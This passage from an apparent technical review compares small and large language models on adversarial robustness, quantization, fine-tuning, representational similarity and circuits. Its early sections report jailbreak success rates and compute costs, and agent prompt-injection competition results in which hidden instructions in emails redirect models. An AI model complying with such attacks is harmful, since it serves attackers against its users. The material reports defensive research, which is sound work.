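At any fixed model size, attackers gained more than defenders when both sides doubled their computation. But each increase in size shifted the balance towards the defender, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less computation than attack if that trend continues.

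The benefit of size also depends on the kind of attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computation three attacks needed to get Qwen2.5 chat models to comply with harmful requests. The table compares the attacks that needed the most and the least computation. Success is the share of requests on which the attack worked within ten steps. Computation is the average number of operations per request, in trillions, needed to succeed on half of the requests.

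| Model size | Expensive attack: success | Expensive attack: cost | Cheap attack: success | Cheap attack: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 20 | 99% | 8 |
| 3 billion | 81% | 174 | 98% | 13 |
| 7 billion | 73% | 400 | 94% | 23 |

The more compute-intensive attack needed 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest. Most of that increase comes from running the largest model, which has 14 times as many parameters and so needs about 14 times the computation at each step. Model size made little difference to the success rate of the less compute-intensive attack. The models had similar safety training but were not matched on score, so the larger model's greater ability could explain some of its resistance.

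Training can greatly change a model's robustness without changing its size. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, after each stage of its training. The low-effort attack succeeded on every request after pretraining, on 50% after the first stage of fine-tuning, and on 67% and 90% after the next two. In another comparison, extra safety training cut one attack's success rate against a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 98% to 75% but raised the high-effort attack's success rate from 36% to 67%. Testing two models with only one attack can therefore be misleading about which is safer.

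Tests of models acting as agents give similar results. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and capability correlated only weakly with robustness. Participants chose their own targets, so the models did not all face equally skilled attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) also reports little or no consistent correlation between capability and robustness in an earlier competition.

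Smaller models are sometimes harder to attack. On *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections, attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and the smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. A weaker model may fail to carry out an injected instruction, which would make it look more robust than it is. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares reward models, which score the quality of text, at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and finds that the 3-billion-parameter model is generally the most robust. Neither study matched its models on score.

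### Compression

Developers often compress a finished model by quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so quantization slightly changes nearly every parameter.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, measured the damage in models of 30 to 220 million parameters, trained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. For a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens and stored at P bits per parameter, the increase in loss was roughly

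C × (D/N)ᵞ × e^(−P/k)

where C, γ and k are constants fitted to the results. The damage grows with the number of training tokens per parameter and rises steeply as the number of bits falls. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more text packs more information into each parameter, so rounding the parameters destroys more of it.

This matters for matched pairs because small models often catch up by training on more text. Suppose a 1-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens matches a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion. The small model has had 1,000 tokens per parameter, 50 times as many as the large one's 20. If γ were 0.5, quantization would raise the small model's loss by about seven times (√50) as much as the large one's. Llama-3-8B was trained on even more text for its size, about 2,000 tokens per parameter, whereas the usual guideline for the most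 efficient use of training computation is about 20.

Kumar and colleagues compared models of different sizes trained on the same amount of text, and quantization degraded the larger ones less. But those models did not have equal loss before quantization, so the prediction for a pair with equal loss is an extrapolation from the formula.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, dispute that the amount of training text is the main cause of quantization damage. They point instead to the learning rate, which developers usually reduce towards the end of training. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage rose early in training, stayed roughly constant over trillions of tokens, and then jumped when the learning rate fell.

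They also trained models of 160 million parameters on 10 to 100 billion tokens, holding the learning rate steady until reducing it at the end, and the damage was about the same for all of them. When they repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with this schedule, the damage grew more slowly with extra text at 70 million parameters and did not grow at 160 million. These comparisons hold size fixed and vary the amount of text, so they do not show how a small model compares with a large one at equal loss.

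In one experiment, models of the same size with similar loss degraded by different amounts when quantized. Those trained with a higher learning rate degraded less and appeared to be in flatter minima. This fits the earlier finding that models trained towards flat minima forget less when fine-tuned. It also means that tokens per parameter is not enough to predict which model in a pair will degrade more.

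### Fine-tuning after long pretraining

Long pretraining can also make a model easier to damage by fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-1B to follow instructions, starting from checkpoints at different points in pretraining. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better before fine-tuning than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but afterwards it was about 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions.

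Both checkpoints are the same size, so comparing them doesn't show how a small model differs from a large one. Springer and colleagues also tested OLMo models with 7 billion parameters and saw no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. At that point, a 7-billion-parameter model has been trained on about 430 tokens per parameter, and a 1-billion-parameter model on about 3,000. This is consistent with small models starting to decline sooner, but the two sizes did not have equal scores.

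The public checkpoints also differed in learning rate, the factor that Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues blame for quantization damage. Springer and colleagues therefore trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, and reduced the learning rate to zero in every run. They added random noise of a fixed strength to the parameters. The more text a model had trained on, the more the noise damaged its predictions. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Past a certain point, the extra damage outweighed the benefit of the extra training.

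Gentler fine-tuning delays that point, but it can also limit how much the model learns. A learning rate that suits the large model may damage the small one, so anyone comparing a matched pair needs to tune it separately for each model. This also affects elicitation, since fine-tuning is one way to bring out what a model can do.

None of these studies took a small and a large model with equal scores, compressed or fine-tuned both, and tested them again. Heavily trained small models are plausibly more fragile, but this has not been tested directly. Testers should compare the versions people will use, because a small model that equals a large one at 16 bits may fall behind at 4 bits.

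## Measuring how similar two models' representations are

Two models can give the same answers to every test question and still represent the questions differently. To check for this, researchers compare relationships between inputs, such as which texts each model represents as close together. They can't compare the models' internal numbers one by one, because a small model may produce 1,024 numbers per layer and a large one 4,096, and the order of the numbers is arbitrary.

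### The procedure

A comparison takes five steps.

1. Give both models the same inputs. If none of the inputs involve chemistry, the comparison can't reveal a difference in how the models represent chemistry.
2. Choose the layers. Small and large models usually differ in depth, so researchers either compare layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway through, or try every pair of layers.
3. Record the activations, which are the numbers each chosen layer produces for each input. The two models may cut a sentence into different tokens, so researchers use one list of numbers per sentence, either the average over all its tokens or the numbers at its last token.
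4. Calculate a similarity measure.
5. Repeat the calculation on controls, such as mismatched inputs, untrained models and two training runs of the same model.

### Three measures

Suppose model A's activations form a table X, with one row per input and one column for each number in the layer, and model B's form a table Y. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts by subtracting each column's average. Its most common version, linear CKA, is then

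CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. Each entry of XᵀY measures how strongly one of A's numbers and one of B's rise and fall together across the inputs. CKA is 0 if no such pair is correlated. It is 1 if one model's representation is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other's. Because the formula squares these quantities, the directions in which a representation varies most dominate the result, and CKA can almost ignore the rest.

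Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances. For every pair of inputs i and j, it calculates how far apart they are in each model, usually as 1 minus the correlation between their activations. Then

RSA = rank correlation between d_A(i, j) and d_B(i, j) over all pairs

RSA uses only the order of the distances, not their exact sizes. It also weights all pairs equally, and most pairs are far apart. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs, and at most 10,000 of them link an input to one of its ten nearest neighbours. The RSA score can therefore be high even if an input's nearest neighbours differ between the two models.

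Mutual nearest neighbours measures only that local agreement. If N_A(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in model A, and N_B(i) is the same for B, the score is

mutual neighbours = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

If a text's three nearest neighbours are texts 4, 9 and 12 in one model and 4, 12 and 30 in the other, the models share two of the three neighbours, and that text contributes 0.67 to the score. The measure does not capture how close the neighbours are or the arrangement of groups of inputs that are far apart.

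### A missing feature that CKA hardly registers

Suppose model A has two features. One tracks the topic of a text and has a variance of 100. The other tracks whether the text describes something hazardous and has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Model B has only the topic feature. In terms of variances and covariances, the CKA formula gives

CKA = 100² / (√(100² + 1²) × 100) ≈ 0.99995

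The score is almost perfect even though model B has no hazard feature. An RSA score based on ordinary distances would also be close to 1. If the hazard feature is +1 for half of the texts and −1 for the rest, it increases the distance in model A between two texts that differ by 14 on topic to at most 14.14.

Mutual nearest neighbours would detect this difference. With 1,000 texts, the ten closest to a typical text differ from it on topic by only a fraction of a point, so the 2-point hazard gap determines which texts are its neighbours in A. All ten share the text's hazard status in A, but only about five do in B, so the score is about 0.5. If only 1% of the texts were hazardous, nearly every text would have the same neighbours in both models, and the score would be about 0.98 even if the variance were still 1. Researchers looking for a rare feature therefore need to include many inputs that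 activate it.

A feature with small variance can strongly affect a model's output. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, studied the last step of ten language models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, which turns the final representation into a score for every possible next token. Xu took the 5% of directions that this step amplifies least and replaced each text's value in them with the average. This changed the tokens' scores less than random changes of the same size did, but on average it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much.

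This is because a prediction often depends on a small difference between a few plausible words. After "She poured the milk into the", both "cup" and "glass" are likely, and a slight change in their relative scores can reverse the choice. Much of the difference between the leading candidates lies in the directions that the last step amplifies least. Xu points out that linear CKA could miss such differences but did not test this. This also supports the hazard example only indirectly, because the representation may still vary considerably in a direction that the last step amplifies little.

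### Identical outputs from different representations

The opposite can happen too. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that networks can compute the same function from very different representations. They studied networks with two layers and no nonlinear steps, whose output is

y = W₂W₁x

Here W₁ turns the input x into the hidden representation, and W₂ turns that into the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the representation but leaves every output the same, because Q and Q⁻¹ cancel.

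Suppose the hidden layer has 100 uncorrelated features, each with a variance of 1. Multiplying one of them by 10, and dividing the output weights that read it by 10, leaves the outputs unchanged. CKA between the old and new representations is then

(10² + 99) / (√100 × √(10⁴ + 99)) ≈ 0.20

These two models agree on every input, even though a similarity score of 0.20 would normally suggest that they are very different. To show how freely representations can vary without affecting performance, Braun and colleagues built a network that solved its task perfectly while its representations of the items formed the shape of an elephant. Two networks can also share a hidden representation but compute different functions, since W₂ can change while W₁ stays the same.

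These networks are the same size and all reach the lowest possible training loss. Solutions whose parameters are as small as the task allows vary much less than others. They all have the same pattern of similarities between inputs and differ only by rotations and reflections. Braun and colleagues found that a network must be in this restricted group to cope with noise in its parameters, but not to cope with noisy inputs or do well on new data.

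That suggests a reason real models might resemble each other more than the proof requires. Liu and colleagues showed that training tends to move towards flat minima, where such noise does little harm. Braun and colleagues report that their results persist in simulations of nonlinear networks, but it is unknown how far those results apply to large language models.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

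*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola, 2024) proposes the best-known form of the convergence hypothesis, that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some models learn from text and others from pictures. As part of the evidence, the paper compared how language models represent captions with how vision models represent the matching pictures. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to have representations more similar to those of the vision models.

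*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to the philosophical part of the claim. It argues that similar activation patterns don't show that two models represent the same thing, and that the hypothesis needs a criterion for what a representation is about.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make a statistical objection. They show that CKA rises with a model's width, the number of numbers in its layers, even when two representations have nothing to do with each other. With thousands of columns and only about a thousand inputs, many columns will correlate by chance. For unrelated random numbers, widths d₁ and d₂, and n inputs, their formula for these chance correlations implies a CKA of about

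√( d₁/(d₁ + n) × d₂/(d₂ + n) )

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated representations of width 1,024 would score about 0.50, and two of width 4,096 about 0.80. Reducing the score at width 4,096 to 0.10 would take about 37,000 inputs. Real representations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so their chance score is usually lower, but it still grows with width. The expected chance score for mutual nearest neighbours does not depend on width. It is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n inputs, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

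Depth can also distort the comparison. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 80-layer models have 6,400, so the deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling. They pair A's activations for one input with B's for another, which destroys any real relationship, and recalculate the score at least 200 times. They then find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the original score:

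corrected score = (raw score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the raw score is below τ

A raw CKA of 0.85 becomes 0.70 if τ is 0.50, but only 0.25 if τ is 0.80. When the reported score is the highest across all layers, the score for each shuffle is too.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, using 1,024 pictures paired with text. The correction lowered linear CKA's correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a version of CKA designed to remove chance similarity, the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01. For mutual nearest neighbours, it barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on one overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle.

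The study's conclusion about overall geometry is a little strong, because several of the global measures remained correlated with capability, at 0.3 to 0.45. The correction removed most of the trend with capability but not the similarity itself, since every pair was still more similar than chance on both kinds of measure. The study shows that raw CKA is unsafe for comparing models of different widths. It doesn't establish how similar two equal-scoring language models are, because it did not match models on score and each pair combined text with pictures.

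### Broad agreement and local disagreement

In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 language models, ranging from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, without matching them on score. To compare local and overall agreement with one measure, they ranked all pairs of sentences by distance in each model. They then calculated representational similarity analysis (RSA) scores using only pairs in which one sentence was among the other's nearest neighbours in at least one of the models.

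On 10,000 sentences from the web, RSA was about 0.10 within neighbourhoods of the nearest 50 sentences, 0.31 for the nearest 2,000 and 0.53 across all sentences. Wu and Khosla conclude that models agree on the broad arrangement of sentences but much less on finer distinctions.

Wu and Khosla don't give a baseline for the 0.10 correlation. If two models were unrelated, about half of the selected pairs would be close in A and at any distance in B, and the rest would be the reverse. With ranks scaled from 0 to 1 and the close pairs near 0, this alone would produce a correlation of about −0.6. A value of 0.10 is therefore well above chance, and the drop from 0.53 exaggerates the disagreement. However, they also tried weights that decline smoothly with distance in both models, which avoids this bias, and still found much lower agreement among nearby sentences.

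Some decline is likely for any two models, because a sentence's near neighbors are all at similar distances from it, so small random differences can change their order. Two training runs of the same model with different random seeds might also show a decline. Without that comparison, we can't attribute the result to differences between model families or sizes.

The finding is compatible with Gröger and colleagues' work on neighbours. They asked whether agreement rises with capability, while Wu and Khosla compared local with overall agreement in the same models. Two models can also share many neighbours but rank them differently.

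Wu and Khosla also tested which properties of a sentence RSA responds to, by comparing one model's representations of the original sentences with another's representations of altered ones. Reversing who did what ("The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president") hardly changed RSA. Changing negation ("Nobody is riding" and "A person is riding") lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18. Even lists of made-up words gave an RSA of 0.31 when both models received the same lists.

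Two models could therefore have a high RSA on ordinary sentences and still differ in the way McCoy and colleagues found among their BERT copies, some of which failed when subject and object changed places. To detect such a difference, the inputs need to include pairs of sentences that are identical except that the subject and object are swapped.

### Similarity before and after a model settles on an answer

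In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) asked whether models that represent a problem similarly also reason similarly. They ran 14 language models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and truthfulness, and later added two models of about 70 billion. In each model, they looked for the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the answer would be correct, and treated that layer as the model's decision point.

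Average CKA was 0.875 before the decision point and 0.274 after it. Usama and Chang conclude that models converge on how they encode a problem but not on how they reason about it.

Usama and Chang did not match the models on score, and accuracy in the main group ranged from 24.5% to 70.9%. A few pairs had similar scores by coincidence, such as LLaMA-3.2-3B (63.6%) and Mistral-7B (63.1%). They don't report CKA for that pair, but CKA fell by more than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs, so it probably fell that much in most of the pairs with similar scores too.

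Their own control weakens the first half of their conclusion. Untrained models with random parameters had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. The score of 0.875 before the decision point is barely higher than the untrained average, so it is poor evidence that the models learned to encode problems in the same way. It may reflect what the models share from the start, such as similar architectures and identical inputs.

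The comparison with untrained models casts less doubt on the finding that later layers differ. The CKA of 0.274 after the decision point is far below the untrained average, which suggests that training made those layers differ. But Usama and Chang don't report the untrained models' scores separately for early and late layers. If untrained models also become less similar in late layers, architecture could explain the drop. Their paper also gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

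Usama and Chang also argue that training makes models' representations less similar. Their CKA scores alone can't support this, because they didn't correct them for width. With 800 inputs and a width of 4,096, unrelated random numbers would score about 0.84, close to the untrained models' 0.864. Gröger and colleagues found that unrelated random networks given the same inputs also get a high raw CKA, which their correction reduces to zero. Training may lower this chance similarity just by concentrating the variance in fewer directions.

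Mutual nearest neighbours gives better support, since model width barely affects the score expected by chance. Untrained models shared 59% of their neighbours, compared with 44% for trained models. The difference could still have a simple explanation, as texts with similar words may produce similar activations in any untrained transformer, while trained models also respond to meaning, which they can represent in different ways.

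The models' representations were, on average, more similar on problems that few models solved, so high similarity did not mean that the models were right. CKA averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. Mutual nearest neighbours showed the same pattern, although for CKA it reversed on maths problems. CKA was also higher on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than on those where they gave the same answer (0.906), but this comparison is less reliable because the two sets of problems differed in size and CKA rises when there are fewer inputs.

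### How size changes a representation

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) compared image classifiers of different widths and depths in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*. In networks that were large for the amount of training data, they found long runs of neighbouring layers with nearly identical representations. These runs largely carried forward one dominant direction and differed from one network to another. Outside them, representations were often similar across widths and depths. Wide and deep networks with similar overall accuracy still made different errors, even though some of their layers had similar representations.

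Dominant directions also appear to explain a difference between small and large language models. In *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, Xu tested whether the distances between representations align more with the directions that the model's last step reads than with random directions. The main comparison used seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In models with a width of 1,024 or less, the late layers gradually lost this alignment during training, even while the loss kept improving. Models with a width of 2,048 or more kept the alignment.

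The small models still had the information they needed for prediction. A few dominant directions had moved out of alignment with what the last step uses, and removing them restored the alignment. Those directions could also lower CKA between a small and a large model, even if the two models had similar information. Xu did not match the models on loss, so the result doesn't show whether the difference would remain between models with equal loss. Xu has since replaced the paper with the study of the smallest directions, whose main text doesn't repeat the claim about size.

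Other properties of a representation depend less on size. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measured how closely the distances between tokens resemble distances along the branches of a tree. The number of parameters was a weak predictor of this resemblance, and the effect of size reversed between some kinds of text. The combination of model family, subject matter and layer mattered more. The study did not compare models of different sizes with equal scores.

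### What a value supports for a matched pair

A raw CKA score such as 0.8 means little until researchers compare it with the seed baseline, and even that comparison can be misleading because chance CKA rises with model width. With 1,024 inputs, chance CKA is about 0.50 between two runs of a small model with a width of 1,024, but 0.63 between that model and a large one with a width of 4,096. A small and a large model could therefore appear more alike than two runs of the small one. Researchers should use shuffling to correct each score separately before comparing them.

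If the corrected similarity between the small and large models is about as high as between two runs of either model, size has changed the overall arrangement of those inputs no more than chance does. It is then reasonable to test whether a tool built on one model's representations, such as a classifier that flags dangerous requests, also works on the other. The tool may still fail, because the second model may lack the feature the tool relies on. The two models may also behave differently on other inputs.

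A value well below the baseline means the representations are arranged differently, but the models may still compute the same thing. Rescaling one feature in the linear network lowered CKA to 0.20 without changing any output. Klabunde and colleagues found that different measures often disagree, so a conclusion is safer if several support it.

To test whether two models differ only by rescaling, researchers can fit a linear map that predicts one model's activations from the other's, then test it on new inputs. For the rescaled network, the map would be perfect in both directions. In the hazard example, A's activations would predict all of B's, but B's would predict only A's topic feature. An average score could still miss this difference, because topic accounts for 100/101 of A's variance and the map from B to A would explain 99% of the total. Researchers would see the missing feature clearly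 only by scoring each feature separately, which requires knowing what A's features are.

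## Comparing the algorithms inside two models

Even a perfect linear map between two models' representations would not show what each model does with them. Both models might represent the numbers in a sum and still add them by different steps. To compare the steps, researchers look for each model's circuit, the subset of its components that carries out the task.

### Finding and testing a circuit

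A transformer layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's representation separately. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits made of these components. In one task, the model continues the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", and they measured success as the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". The search has four steps.

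1. Write a corrupted sentence that reverses the answer, here by changing the second "John" to "Mary".
2. Estimate how much Mary's lead would fall if each connection between components carried its activations from the corrupted sentence instead. Swapping connections one at a time is too slow in a large model, so Tigges and colleagues used a faster approximation.
3. Keep the connections with the largest effects, and find the smallest set that preserves at least 80% of the model's performance.
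4. Run the original sentence with corrupted activations in every connection outside that set, and check the answer.

If Mary's lead is 3.0 in the intact model and 2.5 in the last step, the circuit preserves 83% of the performance. Such circuits often contain less than 5% of a model's connections, so the circuit produces the answer even with nearly everything else corrupted. It may still be incomplete, because the intact model may have other components that do the same job. Tigges and colleagues note that no definitive test for completeness exists.

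Replacing activations gives stronger evidence than a correlation, because a model can carry information that it doesn't use. For example, a simple classifier might read the sentence's length from some layer even if changing that information had no effect on the answer. Measures such as CKA have the same weakness.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found two algorithms in small transformers that all perform addition modulo 59 perfectly. This task means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 59. For example, 40 + 30 = 70, which leaves a remainder of 11.

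Both algorithms place each number a on a circle, at the point (cos wa, sin wa). Here w = 2πk/59, and the whole number k sets the spacing between neighbouring numbers. The Clock algorithm then adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa × cos wb + cos wa × sin wb

The algorithm gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, and subtracting a full turn leaves 30°, which is 1 o'clock.

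The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points instead:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

For 10 and 3 on the 12-hour clock, the midpoint lies in the direction of 15°, at 0.26 of the distance from the centre to the edge. Doubling the angle gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. The network can double an angle t approximately by using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. The resulting score is

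|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the method unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so it can't distinguish the two sums. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give weak scores. The networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

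Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the algorithms apart. In a Pizza network, the score of the correct answer should depend on the difference a − b. Their measure, distance irrelevance, is the average standard deviation of that score among input pairs (a, b) with the same difference, divided by its standard deviation across all pairs. A value near 0 means the difference explains most of the variation.

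They also compared how the score responds to small changes in the representation of a and in the representation of b. The Pizza algorithm uses only the average of the two representations, so the score responds the same way to both changes. The Clock algorithm multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. Finally, they removed all but the three main circles from each network.

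| Test | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Similarity of responses to a and b (1 = identical) | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 100% | 91.4% |

With only one circle left, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. In the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, but the Clock formula explained about 75%, so a formula can fit fairly well even when it describes the wrong algorithm.

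### How architecture affects the choice

To see what determines the algorithm, Zhong and colleagues varied how freely the attention heads could choose which tokens to copy from. They replaced each attention weight M with

αM + (1 − α)

where α is the attention rate. At α = 0, every token gets the same weight, and at α = 1, the heads work normally. Networks with a low attention rate usually learned the Pizza algorithm, and those with a high rate usually learned the Clock. Attention makes it easy to multiply two inputs, while the feed-forward block can easily compute absolute values.

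Width also mattered. In one-layer networks with widths from about 32 to 512, the switch to the Clock came at a higher attention rate in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the feed-forward block more than it helps attention. All the networks in this comparison had 100% accuracy on sums they had not trained on, so this is a rare case of models that differ in size, match on accuracy and use different algorithms. The experiment shows that width can affect which algorithm a network learns, but because ordinary transformers have a fixed attention rate of 1, it doesn't show that this happens in the language models people use.

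Deeper networks more often used neither algorithm. About 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The remaining networks arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out most of the algorithms these networks used.

### Circuits in Pythia models of different sizes

Tigges and colleagues found much more consistency in language models. They traced circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training on 300 billion tokens. Besides the task with John and Mary, the models had to choose a pronoun of the right gender, make a verb agree with its subject, and complete a range of years with an end year later than the start year. The researchers did not match the models on accuracy, but all except the smallest ended training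 with about the same performance on these tasks.

They studied the algorithm for the John and Mary task in the most detail. Some heads detect that a name has appeared twice, and others use that information to steer attention away from the repeated name. The last heads in the circuit either copy "Mary" to the output or lower the score of "John".

To check each step, Tigges and colleagues disabled the heads responsible and compared the effect with that of disabling every component that could have influenced the same point. If disabling all those components cut Mary's lead by 2.0 and disabling only the heads for one step cut it by 1.4, that step would score 70%. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores were generally above 50%, and those for the last step were above 70%. The scores stayed fairly stable through training once the circuit had formed.

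The individual heads were less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over such roles, and the model's performance held up. This model also lacked one type of head that the larger models used to detect repeated words.

Larger models tended to use more components. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit was 0.9 for the task with years, 0.72 for names and for verbs, and 0.6 for pronouns. These figures come from at most six model sizes, so the weaker correlations could be due to chance. Larger models also have more components, so a larger circuit is not necessarily a larger share of the model.

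This is good evidence that models of different sizes can share an algorithm, but it covers only one algorithm in detail. Tigges and colleagues first worked out the algorithm in the 160-million-parameter model, then tested whether the larger models used it too. With a score of 50%, a large model could also have another method. All the models came from one family and trained on the same text. The researchers caution that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow more varied algorithms.

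### Orderly and fractured networks

Networks with the same size and outputs can also differ in how orderly their internals are. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Each picture came from a small network that computed a pixel's colour from its position. The researchers took a network that drew a skull, reset its parameters to random values and trained it with gradient descent, the standard method, to draw the same skull.

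The two networks produced effectively identical pictures but computed them differently. In the Picbreeder network, the left and right sides of the skull shared most of their computation, and changing a single parameter could open the mouth while keeping the skull intact. In the retrained network, the skull's symmetry appeared only in the last layer, and changing any one parameter distorted the picture. Kumar, Clune and colleagues call the retrained network's representation "fractured", because it stores one regularity in several pieces, and "entangled", because things that should be independent affect each other.

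They argue that fractured representations make a model worse at generalising where training data is scarce, at producing new ideas and at learning new material without damaging old skills. They did not measure these effects, and their evidence from language models is mostly indirect. GPT-3, for example, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three attempts but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It might have a single procedure for counting, or separate procedures that cover more cases. A circuit test could distinguish the two by disabling the components that count pencils and checking whether the model can still count chickens.

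Two of the researchers later tested the claim about learning. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, start with a simple example. A network can compute the absolute value of x as

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

and multiply the result by a slope. If training on positive numbers changes only that slope, the function stays symmetric, and changing the slope back restores both sides. A network that has learned the two sides separately has nothing to keep them in step.

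Lehman and Stanley then repeatedly trained picture networks to change one region, for instance by opening and closing the skull's mouth, and measured the damage to the rest of the picture. The Picbreeder networks showed less damage than the conventionally trained ones in all four tasks that suited the Picbreeder networks' organisation. When the task was to paint an arbitrary X on one side of the skull, all the networks showed a lot of damage.

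The researchers also added spare neurons to the Picbreeder networks, with connections so weak that the pictures stayed the same. The more neurons they added, the more the networks forgot, so extra size alone made these networks more fragile. But conventionally trained networks forgot more with the compact Picbreeder architectures than with larger, tuned ones. The effect of size therefore seems to depend on how a network is organised and trained.

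Other work suggests that gradient descent does not always produce fractured networks. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) added a training penalty for activations that a helper network could not easily compress. Picture networks trained this way had more regular representations and nearly identical outputs. With the penalty, a transformer learning division modulo 97 reached 99% accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth of the usual training steps. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) got more orderly picture networks by removing redundant neurons, but only at certain network depths, which varied with the picture. The difference in depth between small and large models might therefore matter here too.

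Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct counterevidence in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They trained small transformers on tokens generated by five hidden processes, each with a three-dimensional state. Tracking every combination of states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take 5 × 2 = 10. The transformers' activations settled into about 10 dimensions. Wider transformers gave similar results, though the models were not matched on score.

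This does not refute Kumar, Clune and colleagues. The five processes were separate, and the transformers were trained on many examples of them, whereas the skull network was trained on a single picture. Shai and colleagues tested whether a model keeps different things separate, not whether it uses one rule wherever that rule applies. A language model might do well on their test and still have several procedures for addition.

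### What counts as the same algorithm

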